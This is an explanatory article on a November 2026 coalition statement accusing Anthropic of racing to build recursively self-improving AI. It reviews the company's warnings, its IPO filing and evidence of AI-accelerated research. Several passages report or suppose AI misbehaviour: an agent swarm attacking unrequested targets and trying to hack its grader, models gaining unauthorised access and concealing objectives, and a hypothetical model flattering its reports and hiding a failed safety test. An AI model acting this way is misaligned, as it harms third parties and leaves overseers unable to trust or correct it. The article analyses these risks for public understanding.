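# The MisAnthropic Statement's objection to Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI

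## What does the MisAnthropic Statement say about self-improving AI?

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is a three-sentence public statement against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. In the first sentence, the signatories write that Anthropic "warns that recursively self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control" but "races to build it first". In the second, they also accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. In the third, they declare that Anthropic is not a safe AI company.

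The statement went online on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The organisation behind it is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI. CAIS wrote in its launch-day press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the CAIS newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that CAIS had led the effort. The later account fits the other evidence better, because the contact addresses on the statement's website are CAIS addresses and Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS and co-wrote the newsletter, is the last name on the original list.

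The signatories are a strange mixture. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. Guillaume Verdon, under the name Beff Jezos, founded the accelerationist movement e/acc and wants AI to arrive as fast as possible. Others include Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open AI models; Rumman Chowdhury, who comes from AI ethics; and Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician. Hendrycks said people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", as Constantin (2026) reported for the technology site TNW in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

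The statement began with about 90 signatories. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) put the number at about 430 the following evening, and Hiscott and Hendrycks reported more than 1,000 by 24 November. Anyone can sign by giving a name and an email address, with title and affiliation optional, so the total mostly measures how far the statement spread. Although a Fields Medal does not make someone an authority on what happens inside an AI company, the original list is more informative than the total because it shows how many camps found the wording acceptable.

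The organisers chose their date to coincide with Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Associated Press figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and beat the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, the figure in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up about 17%. There was no sign in that day's trading that the signatories had scared off buyers, if that was their aim.

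### What recursive self-improvement is

To make a new AI model, researchers write code, gather and clean data, and run many small experiments to see which changes help. Then they use a great deal of computing power for a long training run, test the result, and begin again. Most of this is work at a computer, and current models are good at much of it. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build the next generation.

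A made-up example shows why the loop worries people. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to build, and each generation cuts the time to the next by a third. The next three would take eight months, a little over five, and about three and a half. If this pattern continued, an unlimited number of generations would fit into three years. Real development could not keep accelerating like this for long, because experiments need chips, electricity and time, and a quicker researcher does not shorten a training run. But people would have trouble following what was going on well before development became that fast.

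The term "self-improving AI" covers very different amounts of automation. At the low end, people do the research and AI helps them. For example, a researcher whose training run keeps crashing gives Claude the error message, gets back a corrected script and checks it.

Further along, AI does most of the research while people direct it. A researcher might ask a group of AI agents to make pretraining 10% cheaper (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data). The agents think of forty possible changes, write the code, test each change on a small model, and report that three worked. The researcher chose to work on cost and now decides which changes to use.

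Full recursive self-improvement is the end point, at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. The system decides what the successor should be able to do, trains it, evaluates the result and hands the work over to it. The successor then does the same. No human approves the goal, or checks the result unless someone has deliberately kept a way to check it.

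How much code AI writes is a poor guide to where a company stands on this scale. If AI wrote all the code but people still chose every experiment, the company would be a long way from full RSI.

These differences matter because the signatories do not define RSI, and the two sides of the dispute use the term differently. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used it for AI's "growing ability to build the next generation of AI", and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic (quoted in rahulxyz, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, defines RSI more narrowly as "AI that can build itself" in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*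 (2026). In Amodei's sense, RSI has already begun at several companies, so it is hard to see how anyone could still race to build it first. The charge makes better sense if "it" means full RSI, or at least something much closer to it than what companies have now.

### How the organisers word the charge

In a short preamble above the statement, the organisers write that "Anthropic and its rivals are racing to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. The organisers thus treat the race as common to the industry, but they say Anthropic is unique in presenting itself as a safety company and using that reputation to further its commercial and political ambitions. The statement itself doesn't mention the rivals, although the word "first" implies that they exist, so someone who reads only the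 statement could easily think that Anthropic is racing alone.

The press release is harsher about the technology than the statement is. The statement uses "reckless" to describe Anthropic's attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good". In the press release, CAIS applies the word to the company's "attempt to build recursively self-improving AI and consolidate power", thereby calling the building itself reckless. According to Constantin, CAIS also alleges that Anthropic warns about RSI while pitching it to stock-market investors as a core advantage.

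The Future of Life Institute published its own page on the same day, but it quotes a different closing line from the one on the statement's site. In the institute's version, the signatories want to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Neither phrase appears in the published text, probably because the institute worked from an earlier draft. The difference matters somewhat because curbing a company's political influence is a demand that someone could act on, while in the published line the signatories ask only that "we" reject an attempt to gain power. The statement's own site is the better authority on what they endorsed.

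### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence about self-improving AI contains three claims, and the signatories cite no documents for any of them.

The MisAnthropic Statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power. A published passage would confirm this if the company or one of its leaders linked self-improving AI to a small group, company, state or AI system gaining power that others cannot check. If Anthropic had published only general worries about powerful AI in the wrong hands, the claim would be imprecise but not false, because the signatories attribute to Anthropic a warning about self-improving AI in particular. Only silence on the subject or a denial of the danger would refute the claim.

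The claim about lost control is easier to support, and one quotation is nearly enough. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the September essay that RSI, if left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", and that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". An opponent of the statement would have to show that Anthropic has since withdrawn this warning or that Amodei was not speaking for the company when he gave it.

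The real dispute is over the phrase "races to build it first." With it, the MisAnthropic Statement attributes to Anthropic the goal of building self-improving AI and a wish to do so before others, and implies haste. Evidence of the goal would be plans, staff and computing power that the company devotes to having Claude do AI research, beyond the use that any software company makes of a good coding tool. Evidence of the wish to be first would be documents in which Anthropic treats beating its rivals to this capability as an aim. Evidence of haste would be particular decisions, such as training or releasing a stronger model before finishing safety work that the company considered necessary.

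Evidence that Anthropic is not racing would include holding back a model that was good at AI research, accepting a delay while a competitor went ahead, or spending most of the time it saved on safety work. Its position in the field doesn't show whether it is racing, because a company can lead by being good at making models, and a company in third place can still be racing as hard as it can.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and signed the statement, accuses Anthropic of wearing "two faces" by issuing public warnings while privately pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI) all-out and boasting of it to prospective investors. But much of the evidence on the institute's page is public, including a page on Anthropic's own website and the S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.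 The clearest private item is a leaked investor presentation from 2023. A company with shares to sell also has every reason to describe its advantages. If Anthropic tells investors that self-improvement is one of them, it evidently expects to profit from it, but this doesn't show what it would give up to get there before its rivals.

### Inconsistency and recklessness

The MisAnthropic Statement joins its three claims with "yet", accusing Anthropic of not acting as its own warnings imply it should. Anyone can test this charge by comparing the company's words with its conduct, without first deciding how dangerous recursive self-improvement is. Even an accelerationist who thinks the danger is imaginary could sign in good conscience. Anthropic could also answer the charge by ending its warnings, but if it kept racing just as hard, it would be consistent without being any safer.

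Warning of a danger and then courting it is not always a contradiction, either. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation may be fatal, and then operates, has said nothing false and done nothing hypocritical. Amodei's "very carefully, if at all" leaves room for that kind of defence, provided that Anthropic really is being careful. (The surgeon's patient has consented, of course. Critics of Anthropic would say that this is exactly where the comparison fails.)

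To call Anthropic reckless is to accuse it of knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk with other people's safety. Whether that is true depends on how likely disaster is, how good Anthropic's safeguards are, and what would happen if it held back while its rivals carried on. Comparing quotations cannot settle these questions. But Anthropic cannot claim it was unaware of the danger, because it published warnings about it.

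Soares separates the charge of recklessness from the charge of inconsistency more than most of his fellow signatories do. Posting as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he argues that the company does not behave sensibly by the standards of its own leaders' worldview. He describes their excuse as the belief that they cannot stop AI development but can race more safely than their competitors. He writes that he has no confident answer on whether that could justify building something that threatens everyone's life. But he is confident that anyone who takes on the task also takes on a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

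Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president and another signatory, takes a much more definite position. He writes that most experts expect people to lose control of AI systems that improve themselves autonomously, though he cites no survey. He wants Anthropic to stop pursuing RSI immediately and to push for binding laws that would require its competitors to stop too. In the statement itself, the signatories don't ask Anthropic to stop building self-improving AI.

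## What has Anthropic warned that self-improving AI could do?

Anthropic has warned many times that people could lose control of AI that builds its own successors, so the signatories are right about that. It has also warned that AI could concentrate power, but its leaders were mostly talking about powerful AI in general, and only a few passages connect this danger to self-improvement.

### The warnings before June 2026

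Anthropic gave its oldest and vaguest warning in a 2023 essay, "Core Views on AI Safety". According to the Future of Life Institute, the company wrote that "the use of advanced AI in AI research" could accelerate catastrophic risks. This was a forecast, since such use barely existed at the time. Chatbots could write short snippets of code, which engineers copied into their own files.

Amodei linked self-improving AI to power more clearly in a January 2025 essay about export controls and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He argued that because AI systems could eventually help make smarter ones, a country with a temporary lead might turn it into a lasting one. He wanted the United States and its allies to have the lead, and he used the argument to defend restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, not to argue against self-improvement.

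Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and a co-founder, sounded more worried when he spoke to The Guardian in December 2025. He said humanity would have to decide by about 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He feared that people would lose control of such systems or no longer know what the systems were doing, and that somebody might use them to grab power. His warning comes very close to the sentence in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, because he was talking about AI that trains AI and he named both dangers.

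A month later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) treated the two dangers separately: AI systems that develop goals of their own, and the use of AI by large actors, such as states, to impose totalitarian rule. His concern about the second was largely with autocracies, above all China, but he also saw room for abuse within democracies and wanted "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He discussed self-improvement mainly as a reason to expect all of this soon, since he thought AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation.

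### Three possible futures

In June 2026, Anthropic went into far more detail in *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder. Most of the report is about how much of Anthropic's own research AI already does. Towards the end, Favaro and Clark describe three ways things could go from here.

In one future, progress stalls, either because more computing power and data don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because the world runs short of chips and electricity. Society would still change a lot as existing models spread, and governments would have the most time to adapt. Favaro and Clark include this future "for completeness" but don't think it's likely, because every ability they can measure has kept improving along the same curve.

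In another scenario, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark write that "we're likely heading into this scenario", but they expect bottlenecks to limit the speedup. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

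The remaining future is full RSI. The supply of computing power sets the pace, and people mostly supervise and check. Favaro and Clark call this plausible, and say that how the alignment problem gets solved in such a world, if it does, is among the things they are least certain about. (Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend.)

They reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for this last future, and they write that "we are not there yet". Amodei said three months later that RSI was starting to happen, which doesn't contradict this because he uses the term more broadly, to cover the middle future as well. But Anthropic's use of one term for both futures makes it harder for outsiders to know what it is warning about.

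Some researchers doubted the warning. Critics pointed out that the report came out days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

If Riedl is right, the signatories are still correct that Anthropic issues these warnings. But their accusation would change, because a company that exaggerates a danger to impress investors is misleading people, not knowingly risking that danger.

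### How people could lose control

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The danger he describes does not require AI to behave any worse than it does today, because the same flaws can do much more damage if models become much more capable.

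Amodei illustrated this with an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader" evaluating its performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and proposed in the essay that companies slow down.

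Favaro and Clark describe a different route, in which the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood "until we lose control of them". They don't explain how this would happen, but it isn't hard to construct an example.

Suppose a model has a slight habit of describing mixed results too favourably, because people tended to reward it for good news. While people do the research, this wastes a little of their time. Then the company has the model help build its successor by writing training examples, marking the successor's answers and summarising the test results for staff. The model gives slightly better marks to reports that sound like its own, so the successor learns the habit more strongly. The successor is also more capable, which makes its flattering reports more convincing, and the company puts it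 to work on the next model.

Meanwhile, the staff see less and less of what is going on. If the AI systems produce ten times as much work and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share of the work that reviewers can read falls to a tenth of what it was. They begin to rely on summaries that the models write. Eventually a model plays down a failed safety test, and the people who need to know about the failure are relying on that model's account of it.

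A flaw that becomes more common with each generation would make people lose control only if it also became harder to detect at least as quickly, or if the generations followed one another too fast for anyone to react. Otherwise, people would notice it. For example, a flaw that appears in one task in 10,000 and doubles in frequency with each generation would affect about one task in ten after ten generations, which anyone would notice.

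Anthropic has given reasons to think misalignment is getting harder to detect. In its S-1 filing, the company wrote that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also told investors that models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". In a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that models can also be aware that people are monitoring them, and that this makes their safety harder to judge, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

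*When AI builds itself* includes no measurement of a flaw growing from one generation to the next, so that part of the argument is still a conjecture. Flaws could also shrink with each generation. Favaro and Clark say that sufficiently aligned models might find solutions to the alignment problem that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't. A model that sincerely wanted its successor to be honest would presumably try to remove the habit of giving flattering reports. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well aligned the models are when people hand over the work, and on whether people can still check the results without relying on the models. Favaro and Clark concede that Anthropic might fail to build the tools it would need to tell whether alignment was getting better or worse.

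### How power could become concentrated

Self-improvement could concentrate power by making a lead grow. For example, one company might be three months ahead of another, with a model that doubles the speed of its research, while the follower's model makes research one and a half times as fast. After a year, the leader would have made two years' worth of progress at the speed of research without AI, and the follower eighteen months' worth, so the lead would have grown from three months to nine.

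In practice, followers catch up in ways that this calculation leaves out. They hire the leader's staff, read its papers and copy what its products do. A leader that runs short of chips also gets less out of its better model. It is therefore uncertain whether a lead would grow without limit, but the stakes would be high if it did. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country with powerful AI to an army of Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He thought the comparison could hold even if the weaker country also had AI but was three years behind.

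Power can also become concentrated because those who hold it no longer need other people. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and some of them may refuse. Amodei writes that a fully automated army of drones could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to object to. Similarly, researchers at an AI company who dislike what it is doing can argue, resign or go to the press, and the company has to care because it can't build the next model without them. Once AI does the research, the company has much less reason to heed their objections. Favaro and Clark touch on the wider problem when they write that nobody can easily predict what the economy would look like if human labour stopped being competitive.

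One possible remedy is to have the AI refuse too. Anthropic asks Claude in its written guidance to avoid actions that would "concentrate power inappropriately", according to a commenter who quotes it in the LessWrong discussion *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost*. This would help if a general or an executive gave Claude improper orders. It would help less if training had gone wrong in the way Favaro and Clark fear, because Claude's refusals would depend on that training.

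Amodei also worries about companies. In the June essay he cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases where businesses became powerful enough to capture the state or behave like one, and he writes that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with AI. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission, as one check. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally chooses a majority of the board, but a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders. Someone who took Amodei's warning about companies seriously might want a stronger check.

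Almost none of this argument in the June essay depends on AI building AI. Amodei attributes the danger of a "surprise seizure of power" to the enormous advantages of intelligence and the rapid pace of progress. Self-improvement would quicken that pace, but he doesn't say so there. He mentions self-improvement directly when he discusses the economy, writing that AI's ability to build better AI "may supercharge" growth, and he fears an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". In the S-1, Anthropic warned that "AI deployed at scale" could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, which would be true of very capable AI even if people had built all of it.

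*When AI builds itself* comes closer to what the signatories say. Favaro and Clark think a future where AI does most of AI development is likely, and they warn that it could bring authoritarian surveillance and mass manipulation. With full RSI, they write, the world "could become dominated by the self-improving model" as it outstrips human abilities and spreads through the economy. In that case, the AI system itself would hold the power that nobody could check. These warnings and Kaplan's remarks about power grabs are enough to make the signatories' first claim true.

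The MisAnthropic Statement simplifies what Anthropic has said. Someone who knew only the statement would think the company sees concentrated power mainly as a danger of recursive self-improvement, but most of its warnings about concentrated power apply just as well to powerful AI built by human researchers. The simplification helps the signatories. Every leading AI company warns about powerful AI in general and then builds it, so the contradiction looks sharper if Anthropic seems to have warned about the exact thing it is building.

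### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to its business. These risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. It also warned that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover the losses after a catastrophe.

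*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports two of the company's warnings that bear directly on self-improvement: autonomous work could proceed faster than human reviewers can monitor it, and capabilities could advance faster than the company can develop and test safety measures. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the assigned task or trying to evade oversight. They had gone too far in carrying out their instructions, which is still worrying in a system that might one day run a laboratory.

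Readers disagreed about how alarming the document was. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of stock market listings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, thought the company was playing the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Both reactions make sense, since the language is extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what some of Anthropic's staff say in public.

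Lawyers have good reason to include even remote dangers in a company's risk factors, since investors are more likely to sue over a risk that was left out. A general sentence about extinction is therefore fairly weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, and an admission about something that has already happened is more informative.

Anthropic admitted in an amendment to its S-1 on 2 November that its growing use of AI in research could make capabilities outrun safety work, and that it had in the past failed to notice a substantial acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), which is in Chinese, gives the fullest account of this passage. Its summary says that some models had made leaps in ability without the team noticing, but in the passage it translates, Anthropic missed an increase in the speed of its research. This is less dramatic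 than an unnoticed leap in a model's ability, but it matters for the argument about control, because a company that cannot tell how fast its research is moving will find it hard to know when to slow down.

In the same amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold that its Responsible Scaling Policy sets for dramatically accelerated progress. The policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. Anthropic based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, and said no current model had crossed the threshold. The threshold concerns speed, so Anthropic could cross it without Claude building its successors alone. Anthropic added that it did not intend to let Claude do that without meaningful human oversight, even if it became technically possible.

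### How likely do Anthropic's staff think catastrophe is?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade.

Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* reports that Hubinger also said current models posed little risk and that his concern was about future systems capable of RSI. Critics usually omit this caveat when they quote the number, although it makes the number more relevant to their charge, because it attributes the danger largely to the technology that the signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build.

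Amodei has given a range of 10% to 25%. Nolan describes this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but when Amodei gave the range in a 2023 interview, he was talking about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including through people misusing AI or fighting over it. His figure covers more kinds of disaster than Hubinger's and isn't specifically about self-improvement. Both figures are the personal judgements of well-informed people, not calculations, and are useful mainly as evidence that the warnings are more than legal boilerplate. People who put the chance of human extinction above 10% and still work at an AI company owe the public an explanation, and Anthropic's leaders have tried to give one.

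People could also give up control to AI without a struggle. Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to AI. Amodei rejects the idea. The employees' expectation is not company policy, and it doesn't mean they want this to happen. But it would be a strange way for AI to "escape human control", since people would have chosen to give up that control, and safeguards against a model that disobeys its developers would not prevent it.

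## How much of the work of building Claude does Claude now do?

Claude writes the great majority of Anthropic's code and runs many of its experiments, while people still choose most of what it works on. Since late 2025, Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast as before, and AI is probably the main reason. But most of the figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can check very few of them.

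### How much of the code Claude writes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs by itself.

The critics quote a higher figure. Citing the S-1, the Future of Life Institute writes that Claude is "writing over 90% of its own code", and the French trade publication LeMagIT uses the same number in the headline of its article on the filing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The two figures are compatible. Anthropic's leaders had already publicly said 90% or more, and the company explained in June that their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only merged lines that it could trace to Claude. Some of the untraced lines came from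 other software, so people typed less than 20% of the merged lines.

The phrase "its own code" is a little misleading. A model like Claude gets its abilities from billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically, not from code written line by line. The code in question prepares the data, runs the training, tests the result and delivers the product to customers.

AI can write a very large share of the code while making engineers only modestly more productive. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. One reader objected that good engineers check what they merge, so the guess could be right only if the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen a long way. Anthropic says quality has been rising. Many of its staff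 thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another instance of Claude judged the results.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would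 never have paid someone to spend that long on them.

### How much faster the staff think they are

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, as without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

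People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI (METR, 2026). They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. In a later trial, some of the same developers were about 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. METR thinks the real gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment.

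Gains in speed can also be larger than gains in value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers could be true of someone who finishes a report in a third of the time and then spends the time saved on polishing charts, which adds little value.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that nobody outside the company knows what "four times" means. It could mean that the tasks people did last week would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its whole technical staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. The second claim is much bigger, because people choose tasks that AI is good at and still have to do the rest of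 their jobs. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the figure in the second sense was about 1.55. The poll is decent evidence that staff find Claude very useful, but it is too vague to establish how much faster Anthropic does research.

### How well Claude runs experiments

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it, and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

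Anthropic warns that a real training run would not see this speedup. Wasteful starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, but engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains Claude. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started with the same code. Within a year, Claude went from slightly worse than a skilled person given a working day to far better, at least on a task where someone else had set the goal and the scoring method.

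Anthropic gave Claude more freedom in a project on "weak-to-strong" supervision, which tested whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The researchers measured success as the share of the gap recovered between the weak model's score on its own and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, a method that recovered half the gap would get the strong model to 70%.

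Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People only chose the problem and provided the scoring rubric.

The agents did better partly because they put in more work. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power, whereas two people working a normal week would put in about 80 hours between them. But $18,000 is not much for a research project, and a company can run agents in parallel more easily than it can hire people. The more serious caveat is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents may have found something that worked mainly in the small test setting, which is a common problem when a search optimizes for a single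 score.

### METR's estimate that progress has doubled

None of these measurements show how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. For that, the critics rely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Future of Life Institute cites it as evidence that the pursuit of RSI has sped up AI development "by a factor of nearly 2x".

The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free. It did not try out the unreleased models itself.

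METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models improve at well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. Its main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of a public index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many tests into a single number. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This does not mean that the models are twice as capable, or that a training run takes half as long.

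METR could include models that Anthropic had not released, and the newer ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. The newer internal models make that interpretation hard to believe.

The estimate is very uncertain. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's models may also have improved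 unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

Most of the team nevertheless judged that progress had roughly doubled, based partly on evidence the public cannot see. They said they wouldn't be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute (the computing power it uses for training). It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. The Future of Life Institute credits AI with the whole speed-up and leaves out the uncertainty, but its "nearly 2x" is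 close to METR's best guess.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the company's estimate was so close to two.

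METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. That check would have helped people judge whether Anthropic is racing.

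METR kept control of its conclusions and saw evidence it could not publish, so its judgement deserves more weight than the index alone. But a reader with only the public evidence can be fairly sure that progress sped up, and much less sure that it doubled.

### Why the numbers differ

Engineers merge eight times as much code, staff say they produce four times as much, and the models improve about twice as fast. These figures can all be roughly right, because making one part of a job faster speeds up the whole job by less. In computing, the rule for this is Amdahl's law:

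overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent on coding and 20 on deciding what to try and discussing the results. If Claude makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes 8 hours and the project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if Claude could write the code instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project would be only five times as fast. That is the limit for any value of s when p is 0.8.

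The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but Kwa shows that this can't be quite true at Anthropic. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Then even instant coding would let them do only twice as much research and write only twice as much code. In fact they write eight times as much, so each piece of research must now come with more code, because people run extra experiments, build extra tools or let Claude write longer programs than necessary.

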